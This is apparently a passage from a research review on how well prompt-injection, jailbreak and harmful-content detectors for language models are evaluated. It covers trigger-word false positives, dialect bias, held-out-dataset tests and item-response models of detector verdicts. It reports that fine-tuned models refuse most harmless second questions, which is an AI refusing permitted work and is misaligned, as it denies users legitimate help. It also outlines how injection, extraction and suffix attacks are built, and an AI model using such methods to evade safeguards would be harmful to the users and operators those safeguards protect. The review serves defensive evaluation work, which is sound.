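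| Detector | Ordinary safe prompts | Prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Comparing the last two columns shows that removing trigger words lowered false positives by 0.9 to 30.1 percentage points. This comparison is fairer than the one Li and colleagues emphasise, which finds increases of 40 to 50 points between the first two columns, because those columns contain different prompts. For Lakera Guard, a commercial product, trigger words account for only about 11 points of the 49-point increase, so something else about the prompts must explain the rest. Trigger words matter a great deal for ProtectAI's detector and hardly at all for Deepset's, which flagged most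 harmless prompts anyway.

Results for the same product can also vary between studies. Lakera Guard was one of the better performers on NotInject when Li and Liu tested it in 2024, but it is a commercial service and may have changed since.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, used harmless prompts that keep both the structure and the vocabulary of an attack. Their attacks begin with an ordinary request that suits the application, such as a question about shares. A linking phrase then directs the model to something new, and a malicious instruction follows. In the harmless versions, the linking phrase contains trigger words but the final instruction is innocent. For example, a user asks how Python functions work and adds that, "once that's obeyed", the assistant should write one that prints a greeting backwards.

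In six subject areas, ProtectAI's detector flagged between 27% and 82% of the harmless versions and missed between 15% and 31% of the attacks. GPT-4o, acting as judge, flagged 3% to 13% and missed 7% to 16%. The first Prompt Guard caught every attack but also flagged all or nearly all harmless prompts in five areas and 24% in the sixth, Python programming. Its broad injection label, which covered "hello!", may partly explain these false positives.

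The results for two other detectors look doubtful. Kholkar and Ahuja report that FMOPS flagged no prompts, harmless or malicious, although Li and colleagues found that it flagged most ordinary prompts. Kholkar and Ahuja also report that Li and Liu's detector missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts in five areas. That means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but in reverse, so swapped labels are a plausible explanation.

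Kholkar and Ahuja then trained new detectors for three of the areas on their own data. False positives fell to between 0% and 2%, and the detectors missed almost no attacks. Again, better data fixed the problem it was designed to fix. But on NotInject, which comes from a different source, their approach still flagged about 21% of the harmless prompts, compared with 13% for Li and Liu's detector.

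### Where a request appears

Developers can also fine-tune a chat model to resist injections without a separate detector. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on prompts containing two harmless exam questions in a row. They counted how often the model refused each question.

| Model | Refused the question in first place | Refused the question in second place |
|---|---|---|
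| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

These figures are for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The questions were equally harmless in both places, and the original models treated them much the same in either place, so the fine-tuning must have trained the models to treat whatever comes later as suspect.

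That lesson is understandable because attackers often append their instruction to legitimate text, as in the *CAPTURE* attacks. But a late position is very weak evidence of an attack when one user has asked two questions.

### Dialect and language

Changing a prompt's dialect changes its wording but not what the writer wants. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 prompts from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, scored a prompt describing a photograph of an unmade bed at 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

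NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English. The figure rose to 32.4% for African American English and 43.8% for Chicano English, stayed about the same for Indian English, and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until these were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a separate language model. The errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the increase.

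Results differed for other filters. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety of English. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in Standard American English, 3.1 percentage points fewer in African American English and 4.6 fewer in Jamaican English. An operator therefore can't correct for dialect by adjusting every filter's threshold the same way, since some filters would need a higher threshold and others a lower one.

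The training data again seems largely responsible. Kim and colleagues retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on standard English only, and its false positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 points. The gap disappeared when they trained it on equal shares of all six varieties, and including even 1% dialect prompts reduced it to below 0.2 points. The gap may be harder to close on prompts from real speakers, because the training and test prompts came from the same machine translation and no native speakers checked them.

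Labels can carry the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew it was probably in African American English.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests how language affects detectors that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the request into five languages and left everything else, including the action, unchanged. As a placebo, they made trivial changes to the spacing of the English request to measure how often a detector changes its verdict even when the wording stays the same.

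Translation changed up to 12.1% of a detector's verdicts, 10.5 points more than the placebo did. Among the smaller detectors, the effect was greater for languages with less available training data, such as Swahili and Amharic. One model with 30 billion parameters blocked 5.0 points more safe actions when the request was in Amharic, and one with 9 billion caught 7.4 points fewer attacks. Chatbots' own safeguards don't always weaken in less common languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English.

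The most capable models hardly changed their verdicts. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, so its verdicts were stable because they didn't depend on the request. A stable score is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the detector also responds to changes that should matter.

### Politeness and literary form

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also reworded the English requests to be polite, casual or terse, or to contain typing errors. For general-purpose models, none of these changes raised the share of altered verdicts more than 1.4 points above the placebo. The four detectors built for agents were more sensitive, with averages of 1.3 to 3.5 points. These effects are small, though the detectors received the agent's actions as well as the request.

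Guard models that take only text as input can be less consistent. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot responses and checked whether any paraphrase changed a guard model's verdict. One model assigned a 98% probability of being safe to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that", but only 41% to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". Both are refusals, but the second contains the word "unsafe".

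Ordinary paraphrases changed at most 0.8% of verdicts on responses that the six guard models had confidently rated safe, but between 36% and 75% of verdicts on those they had confidently rated unsafe. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the unsafe group was small, and the model that wrote the paraphrases may sometimes have toned down the harmful content.

Literary styles had a larger effect on safe text. When Pinneri and Louizos had safe responses rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama or a pirate, Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 6.5% of them and IBM's Granite Guardian on 18.9%. After the models were trained to score paraphrases consistently, their verdicts changed less often under ordinary rewording but more often under the literary rewrites of safe responses, at 10.0% and 26.9%.

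### How far each change moved the result

The table lists what each experiment changed. The effect sizes are not directly comparable, because some are based on detectors' verdicts and others on whether chatbots refused or answered.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Task, topic and level of detail | Not measured for detectors; chatbots averaged 0.42 out of 1 for safe, helpful answers | Uppaal and colleagues |
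| Wording of dual-use requests | Meaning | Chatbots gave both safe and unsafe answers to 25% of requests | Uppaal and colleagues |
| Harmful content, removed | Grammar and length | Probes still flagged 63% to 92% of prompts | Wang and colleagues |
| Form of the cleaned prompts | Harmless meaning | Share flagged fell to between 0% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trigger words, removed | The rest of the prompt | False positives fell by 0.9 to 30.1 points | Li and colleagues |
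| Position in the prompt | Type of question | Refusals by fine-tuned models rose from 1–6% to 34–90% | Li and colleagues |
| Dialect | Content of the image description | One filter's false positives changed by between −7.5 and +28.2 points | Kim and colleagues |
| Language of the request | The action under review | Up to 12.1% of verdicts changed | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
| Tone and typing errors in English | The action under review | At most 1.4 points above placebo for general-purpose models | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
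| Literary style of a safe response | Meaning | Two guard models changed 6.5% and 18.9% of verdicts | Pinneri and Louizos |

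## Tests on data sets and attack types the detector has not seen

The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on one pair of data sets partly learned the form of the harmful requests. Pooling many data sets with different formats might avoid this. To check, a developer has to test the detector on prompts it did not train on, and the result depends heavily on which prompts she holds out.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

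Researchers usually test a detector by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into, say, five parts, train the detector on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every part has served as the test set. Shuffling puts prompts from each data set into both training and testing. Suppose the pool includes 10,000 business emails from the energy company Enron, all benign. The detector trains on about 8,000 of them and can correctly label the other 2,000 just by recognising Enron emails, without having learned anything about attacks.

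In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the data sets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every data set. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that kept nine whole data sets out of training. Fomin left out each data set in the pool in turn and measured how far the result fell below cross-validation.

In Fomin's pool, a detector could label most prompts correctly just by recognising which data set each came from. After Fomin merged two collections of password-stealing prompts, six of the data sets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Based on the published counts, giving every prompt the more common label in its data set would be correct for about 90% of the 105,000 prompts.

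Fomin trained a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. Across the six data sets with official test splits, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower when the data set was left out of training, though the two accuracies for each set come from different samples of its prompts.

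The gap in AUROC was between 8.0 and 16.5 points across four language models from three families. Performance also dropped on data sets containing both labels, with accuracy falling by 12.5 points on five of them. Results for individual data sets were hard to predict. On InjecAgent, which hides attacks in the output of an agent's tools, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks when it used Llama's activations and none when it used those of the smallest Qwen model.

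Part of the fall in AUROC may come from the method. An entirely malicious data set has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from every round, and each round used a separately trained probe. If one probe gives generally lower scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 for some data sets to 0.73 for another. But the probes also ranked prompts poorly within some data sets, with an AUROC of only 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and code.

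Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that an early version of its detector did well on familiar data but had an F1 of only 0.46 on a data set it had not seen. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their own company's detector by leaving out each of 16 benchmarks in turn. The detector scored far below its average on one built around role-play.

A data set held out of training may still contain prompts the detector has seen. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) notes that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other will have trained on some of the test prompts.

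### Data set identity as a confound

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 data sets a prompt came from, based on a model's activations. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations, and 96.6% of the time when a sparse autoencoder first broke them down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

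A prompt's origin can leave subtler traces than its format. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detectors. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97% on harmful requests. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After the researchers had another model paraphrase those prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much.

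These results show that information about the source is available to a detector. It is harder to tell whether the detector relies on that information, and Fomin tried to find out in two ways.

In the first, Fomin looked for features whose importance depended on a single data set. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when data set i is left out. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio across all the data sets:

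rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A retention near 1 means that no single data set matters much to the feature's weight. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give shares from 14% to 56% for Llama.

Removing these shortcuts had little effect, although it should have closed much of the gap if they caused it. Removing all 14 changed the average AUROC on mixed data sets from 0.867 to 0.866, and removing Gemma's 22 raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The probe may still rely on information about the source that is spread over many features, but the experiment does not support the simpler idea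 that a few bad features cause the gap.

In the second approach, Fomin found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the data set and removed them. Accuracy on unseen data sets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. This suggests that the data-set directions also carried information useful to the probe. About 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay within them, compared with 0.4% for random directions. The effect of removing them varied widely between data sets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a collection of attack emails and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

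Some overlap of this kind seems unavoidable with these data, because every InjecAgent prompt contains an injection in a tool's output and few other prompts in the pool do. Coming from InjecAgent and containing such an injection are therefore almost the same property here, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate them. Five standard remedies, including giving small data sets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points.

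### Detection rates by attack type

Fomin also ran several existing detectors on the pool. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each one flagged. The extraction attacks try to make a model reveal a secret password from its instructions. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B with a short instruction to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. The probe is Fomin's own, tested on data sets it was not trained on.

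| Type of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 73.6 | 96.6 | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 8.0 | over 99.9 | 7.1 | 66.7 |
| Extraction attacks | 100.0 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 31.8 | 79.2 |
| Benign prompts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

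Deepset's detector flags nearly every prompt, including most of the benign ones, so its high detection rates are not evidence that it measures maliciousness in general. Llama Guard catches almost all harmful requests but few extraction attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 does the opposite. If both detectors measured the same property, prompts with a lot of it should score high on both.

The extraction figures need some caution because almost all of these prompts come from one password game, and all of them begin with the same instruction to keep the password secret. Fomin joined the parts of each conversation into one text for Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI, so both detectors received that instruction every time. They may have reacted to it rather than to the attack, which would help explain how three detectors caught 100.0% of about 10,000 prompts.

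The contrast holds even without the extraction attacks. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks, while ProtectAI caught none of the harmful requests and 73.6% of the jailbreaks. Their false positive rates were similar, at 3.0% and 4.2%.

### Could thresholds or training explain it?

Llama Guard flagged more benign prompts than Prompt Guard 2 did but caught fewer jailbreaks, indirect injections and extraction attacks. Different thresholds alone cannot explain this result. If both detectors ranked all prompts in the same order, the one that flagged more benign prompts would also catch at least as many attacks of every type. The two detectors must therefore rank prompts differently.

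Fomin also adjusted the probe's threshold to match Llama Guard's false positive rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard then detected 97.4% of harmful requests and 27.4% of indirect injections, while the probe detected 63.9% and 60.4%. Again, no change of threshold would make the two detectors' rates match in both categories.

Differences in training are a better explanation. Meta built Llama Guard to detect harmful content and Prompt Guard 2 to detect attempts to override instructions, so it makes sense that each does best on the task it was built for.

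Even if this explanation is right, the results count against maliciousness being a single property. If harmful requests and attempts to override instructions were both examples of it, a detector that had learned maliciousness from one should do reasonably well on the other. Llama Guard and ProtectAI show little of this transfer, as one would expect if intent and technique were different properties.

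The judge provides a check that involves no training at all. Its instruction originally didn't mention indirect injections, and in a test of different wordings it caught 11.0% of them with a false positive rate of 1.4%. When Fomin named them in the instruction, it caught 23.5% and its false positive rate fell to 0.5%. A new threshold would normally raise or lower both figures together, so the new wording must have changed what the model was looking for. (A version that cast the judge as a security analyst caught 93.0%, but it also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.)

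In another experiment, Fomin left one whole attack type at a time out of the training data. The probe's accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both sets of them were left out, so training on jailbreaks and injections was evidently a poor substitute for training on harmful requests. Accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by one point or less when those types were left out. This could mean that they share something with the rest of the pool, or that training on other data sets of the same type had never helped much.

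### Opposite profiles within one type of attack

If opposite profiles indicate different properties, detectors built for the same kind of attack should not have opposite profiles. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested this on fifteen prompt injection detectors, using BIPIA and two simulated environments for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu ran the agents' correct tool calls with and without attacks in the data, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement. The table shows the percentage of injections that some of these detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

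| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |

PIGuard's and Prismor's results on BIPIA and AgentDojo are as opposite as Llama Guard's and ProtectAI's on harmful requests and jailbreaks, even though every positive prompt in BIPIA and AgentDojo is an indirect injection. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Their rankings on the two agent environments had a correlation of 0.28, which is not statistically significant with fifteen detectors.

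Liu attributes the differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though these did not include the attacks in Liu's main test. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's text did not improve detection when the text appeared in a new setting. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on attacks in tool outputs, did best in both agent environments, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test data.

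The developers' choice of examples can affect jailbreak detectors just as strongly. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of one family of attacks, which add a suffix to a harmful request. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the malicious reference prompts with similar attacks, MTK caught all of the suffix attacks, but its average detection rate for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement reduced detection of the suffix attacks from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

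Opposite profiles are therefore weaker evidence for separate constructs than they seem. PIGuard and Prismor have opposite profiles on BIPIA and AgentDojo, but that alone doesn't show that the two data sets measure different kinds of maliciousness. The contrast between Llama Guard and ProtectAI is stronger evidence because it matches a distinction their developers drew before the test. A reader of the developers' definitions could have predicted which of these two detectors would do well on which prompts, but not that PIGuard would fail on AgentDojo.

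### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A detector can miss a new type of attack because it ranks the attacks below benign prompts, or because it ranks them correctly but scores them all below the threshold. Only a ranking failure suggests that the score measures the wrong thing.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, separated the two by setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts and keeping that threshold for every later test. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed only 1.0% of jailbreaks. When Biswas hid instructions at the end of documents, the detector missed 21.7% of those that inserted scams or misinformation and 69.3% of those that merely changed how the model answered, for example by making it reply in another language. Its AUROC was 0.894 for the first group and 0.625 for the second, so most of the difference was in the ranking.

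Meta's definition of "malicious" for Prompt Guard 2 does not mention harm, yet the detector did much better on injections with harmful content than on other injections in the same position in the same kinds of documents. Its score seems to mix technique with topic or intent, although there were only 60 harmful injections and their wording also differed from that of the others.

A language model acting as judge missed even more of the second group, 80.5%, but its AUROC was 0.909. It mostly ranked the injections above the benign documents, but the old threshold was too high to flag most of them. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case of this with the suffix attacks on Llama 2, where MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A table of detection rates at one threshold would make these two failures look like Prompt Guard 2's, so it helps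 to read Fomin's table alongside AUROC figures where they exist.

### Newer guard models

The *BELLS-O* comparison covers more recent detectors than Fomin's. The larger Qwen3Guard was the strongest guard model on plain harmful requests, catching 94.9% of them and flagging none of the 300 benign prompts. But Waibl and colleagues ran most specialised detectors only on the task their developers built them for, so there is no figure for Qwen3Guard on jailbreaks or injections to compare with Llama Guard's.

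The study includes harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, like the banana bread role-play, and labels them benign. The five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and injections each flagged more than 25% of these prompts on average. The commercial product Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers also tested general-purpose language models, asking them only whether a prompt was harmful. These models had a median false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the dedicated detectors.

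The order was reversed on prompt injections, where PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3% and no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. Waibl and colleagues point out that an instruction about injections might have narrowed this gap. The dedicated detectors again did well when prompts were labeled by technique and badly when they were labeled by intent.

### Several constructs or one bad measurement

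A detector can fail on a new data set whether maliciousness is one property or several. If it is one, the detector may have learned a poor measure of it, such as a format that happened to accompany attacks in training. If it is several, the detector may have learned one of them and then been tested on prompts that are malicious because of another. Both explanations predict the fall from 0.996 to 0.912, so the size of the fall doesn't show which is correct.

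In Fomin's results, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when it had not trained on the set being tested, although both sets consist of plain harmful requests. If every such gap marked a new construct, there would be nearly as many constructs as data sets. Bad measurement is a more natural explanation here, and it could also explain some of the gaps between attack types.

Success on new data would be just as ambiguous, because a detector that measures a mixture of intent and technique could also do well on many unseen data sets. An AUROC of 0.912 is far above chance, so something carries over between data sets, but it might be intent, technique, a mixture of the two, or alarming words that many attacks share.

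A test on withheld data can rule out some of these explanations if researchers also control the confounds. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a design that keeps whole attack types out of training and controls where the instruction appears and whether the prompt contains words typical of attacks. If a detector trained this way failed on a new attack type, position and vocabulary would not explain the failure, and a difference between the attack types themselves would be a more plausible cause.

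## Item response models that separate several traits

Llama Guard and ProtectAI's detector rank the same prompts differently, so changing their thresholds would not reconcile them. Researchers can use item response theory (IRT) to estimate what each detector responds to. Psychologists and exam designers developed IRT because questions differ in difficulty, so two students with the same number of correct answers may not be equally able. An IRT model explains each answer by a hidden trait of the student and properties of the question. When the model is applied to detectors, prompts take the place of students and detectors take the place of questions.

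### From one trait to two

The usual model with one trait is

P = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- P is the probability that a detector flags a prompt.
- θ (theta) is how much of the trait the prompt has. By convention, the average prompt has a θ of 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the detector's difficulty, the value of θ at which it flags half of the prompts.
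- a is the detector's discrimination, or how steeply its flags increase with θ.

A detector with a = 2 and b = 1 flags 12% of prompts with θ = 0, 50% with θ = 1, and 88% with θ = 2.

If a is positive for every detector, each detector is more likely to flag a prompt with a higher θ. Real detectors broke this rule in Fomin's tests. Llama Guard flagged harmful requests far more often than benign prompts, so on a single scale the harmful requests should have a higher θ. ProtectAI's detector should then also flag them more often, but it flagged some benign prompts and none of the harmful requests.

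A model with two traits can accommodate this:

P = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here θ₁ could be the prompt's harmful intent and θ₂ its use of an attack technique. The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the detector responds to each trait. The intercept d, which replaces the −ab of the first equation, sets how readily the detector flags a prompt that is average on both traits. The model can include more traits by adding a term for each.

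In this model, a high level of one trait can make up for a low level of the other, because only the weighted sum matters. The model may be too simple for some detectors. Luo and colleagues found that wrappers slightly raised the average score of benign requests and lowered that of harmful ones. Adding a fixed amount to the sum can't do both, so a model of their detector would need another term that combines the two traits, such as a₃θ₁θ₂.

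### Two prompts and three detectors

As an example with invented numbers, suppose prompt X is a plain harmful request with an intent of 2 and a technique of 0. Prompt Y asks for a banana bread recipe inside an elaborate jailbreak wrapper, and has an intent of 0 and a technique of 2. Three detectors all have d = −1 but different weights.

| Detector | Weights (intent, technique) | Chance of flagging X | Chance of flagging Y |
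|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| B | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| C | (0.2, 1.5) | 0.35 | 0.88 |

For detector A and prompt X, the sum is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 − 1 = 1, and logistic(1) is 0.73. Prompt Y gives detector A the same sum. Detector B's sums are 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 2 for X and 1.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6 for Y. An operator who has only detector A sees 0.73 for both prompts and can't tell that one asks for something harmful and the other for a recipe.

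If a researcher fitted a one-trait model to many detectors like these, what it hid would depend on the mix:

- If every detector resembled A, one trait would fit perfectly, because the flags would depend only on the sum of intent and technique. A good fit therefore doesn't show that detectors respond to a single property.
- If most detectors resembled B, the trait would be close to intent. A lone detector like C would get a discrimination near zero and look like a bad detector, even though it is good at finding attack techniques.
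- If B and C were equally common, X and Y would both have an average of 0.62. The model would probably give them about the same θ and treat the systematic disagreement between detectors as random noise.

### Whose trait it is

The same equations can describe several kinds of data, and the trait belongs to something different in each.

| Who responds to the text | Recorded response | What has the trait |
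|---|---|---|
| Chatbots answering prompts | Safe or unsafe answer | The chatbot |
| Detectors judging labelled texts | Correct or incorrect verdict | The detector |
| Detectors or people judging prompts | Flag, score or rating | The prompt |

Safety researchers mostly use IRT to study chatbots. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), θ is a language model's tendency to respond safely, and b is how hard it is to respond safely to a given prompt. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the same setup to 192 models, and Zhang and colleagues use this setup to compare safeguards across languages.

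A prompt's b is closer to a summary of how chatbots responded to it than to a measure of how malicious the request is. A blatant request for bomb instructions would have a low b if nearly every chatbot refused it, while a mild request that chatbots often mishandle would have a high one.

Coding detectors' verdicts as correct or incorrect also changes what the trait means. If every detector wrongly flags the question about killing a frozen Python process, it is scored as hard for detectors to classify. If the researcher records the flags themselves, the same question gets a high θ, which shows what the detectors are reacting to.

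An item response model can measure prompt maliciousness only if it treats the trait as belonging to the prompt. Researchers already model other texts this way. *VetScore* (2026) had annotators rate the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions, and its model estimated each claim's harm potential separately from each annotator's sensitivity to harm. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats quality as a trait of the text that a language model judges.

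### Choosing the number of traits

Adding a trait never makes a model fit its own data worse, so a researcher needs another way to decide when to stop.

Fit indices compare the correlations a model predicts with those in the data. Two common ones are the comparative fit index (CFI), usually considered good above about 0.95 (1 is best), and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), usually considered good below about 0.06 (0 is best). Researchers can make both look better by dropping questions that fit the model poorly.

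Parallel analysis compares the real data with random data that has the same number of rows and columns. The researcher keeps only the traits that explain more variation than their counterparts in the random data.

Held-out prediction means fitting the model to some of the responses and predicting the rest. An extra trait that only describes noise will not improve these predictions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, uses this method to compare models with one to ten traits, with five random splits that each hold back 20% of the responses. It then tests models whose traits the researchers specified in advance, and checks whether any of those traits correlate so highly that they are practically interchangeable.

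None of these methods identifies what a trait is, so a second trait that improves predictions might be attack technique or prompt length.

### General and specific traits

A bifactor model is a compromise between one trait and several:

P = logistic(a_G θ_G + a_S θ_S + d)

Every detector responds to a general trait, θ_G, and to at most one specific trait, θ_S. Guard models might share a specific trait related to intent, and prompt-attack classifiers might share one related to technique. The model assumes that the general and specific traits are uncorrelated.

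If the traits have equal spread, the general trait accounts for a_G² / (a_G² + a_S²) of the variation that the two traits produce in a detector's weighted sum. With invented weights of a_G = 1.2 and a_S = 0.5, this share is 85%, so a score for the general trait would lose little. With a_G = 0.6 and a_S = 1.2, it is only 20%.

A large general trait would be good evidence that one score can summarise the detectors' verdicts, but like any dominant factor, it could reflect alarming vocabulary rather than maliciousness. Bifactor models are also so flexible that they often fit well even when a different structure produced the data.

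Correlated traits cause a further ambiguity. Suppose guard models respond only to intent, prompt-attack classifiers respond only to technique, and intent and technique correlate at 0.36. A bifactor model in which a general trait accounts for 36% of the variation in each makes identical predictions. The flags therefore can't show whether a property called maliciousness influences both, or whether people who want harmful things use wrappers more often.

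### What the data cannot separate

Even when a model has the right number of traits, it doesn't determine which traits they are. In the example with prompts X and Y, a researcher could replace intent and technique with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Prompt X would change from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41), and Y from (0, 2) to (1.41, −1.41). Detector B's weights would change from (1.5, 0.2) to (1.20, 0.92), and every predicted probability would stay the same. But the first trait would look like general maliciousness, and X and Y would have equal amounts of it.

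This change of axes is a rotation. Researchers often choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, which is reasonable for exploring data but can't prove that a trait exists. To identify the traits, they can fix some weights at zero in advance or include prompts whose intent and technique they already know.

The units are also arbitrary, so a prompt with a θ of 2 is not twice as malicious as one with a θ of 1. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show that shifting and stretching the trait leaves every predicted response unchanged if the other parameters change to match. They therefore fix the origin and unit by convention.

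A more serious problem arises if every harmful request has a wrapper and no harmless request does, and it affects the multitrait-multimethod matrix too. In the model, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ then becomes (a₁ + a₂)θ. We can estimate from the data that the two weights add up to 1.7, but not whether they are (1.5, 0.2), (0.2, 1.5) or (0.85, 0.85). No statistical method can tell these apart, because detectors with any of these weights would behave identically on these prompts. Partial overlap is less serious. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.56 between two predictors makes the variance of their estimated weights about 1.5 times as large as with no correlation, while a correlation of 0.95 makes it about 10 times as large.

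IRT models also assume local independence, which *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) describes as responses being independent of one another once the trait is given. If two detectors each flag half of the prompts at a certain θ, about a quarter of those prompts should get flags from both. If 40% do, something else connects the detectors, such as another trait or a shared mistake.

Detectors with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes. In a study of 38 language models, those that produced their outputs in similar ways tended to be wrong in similar ways (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). Methods for estimating error rates from agreement between models usually assume independent errors and fail when models share them, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

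Suppose most of the detectors in a study learned from the same prompts to treat "kill" as a sign of danger. The model estimates θ only from their agreement, so it will give a higher θ to harmless prompts containing that word. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which errors that a judge repeats within a response can't be distinguished from a property of the response.

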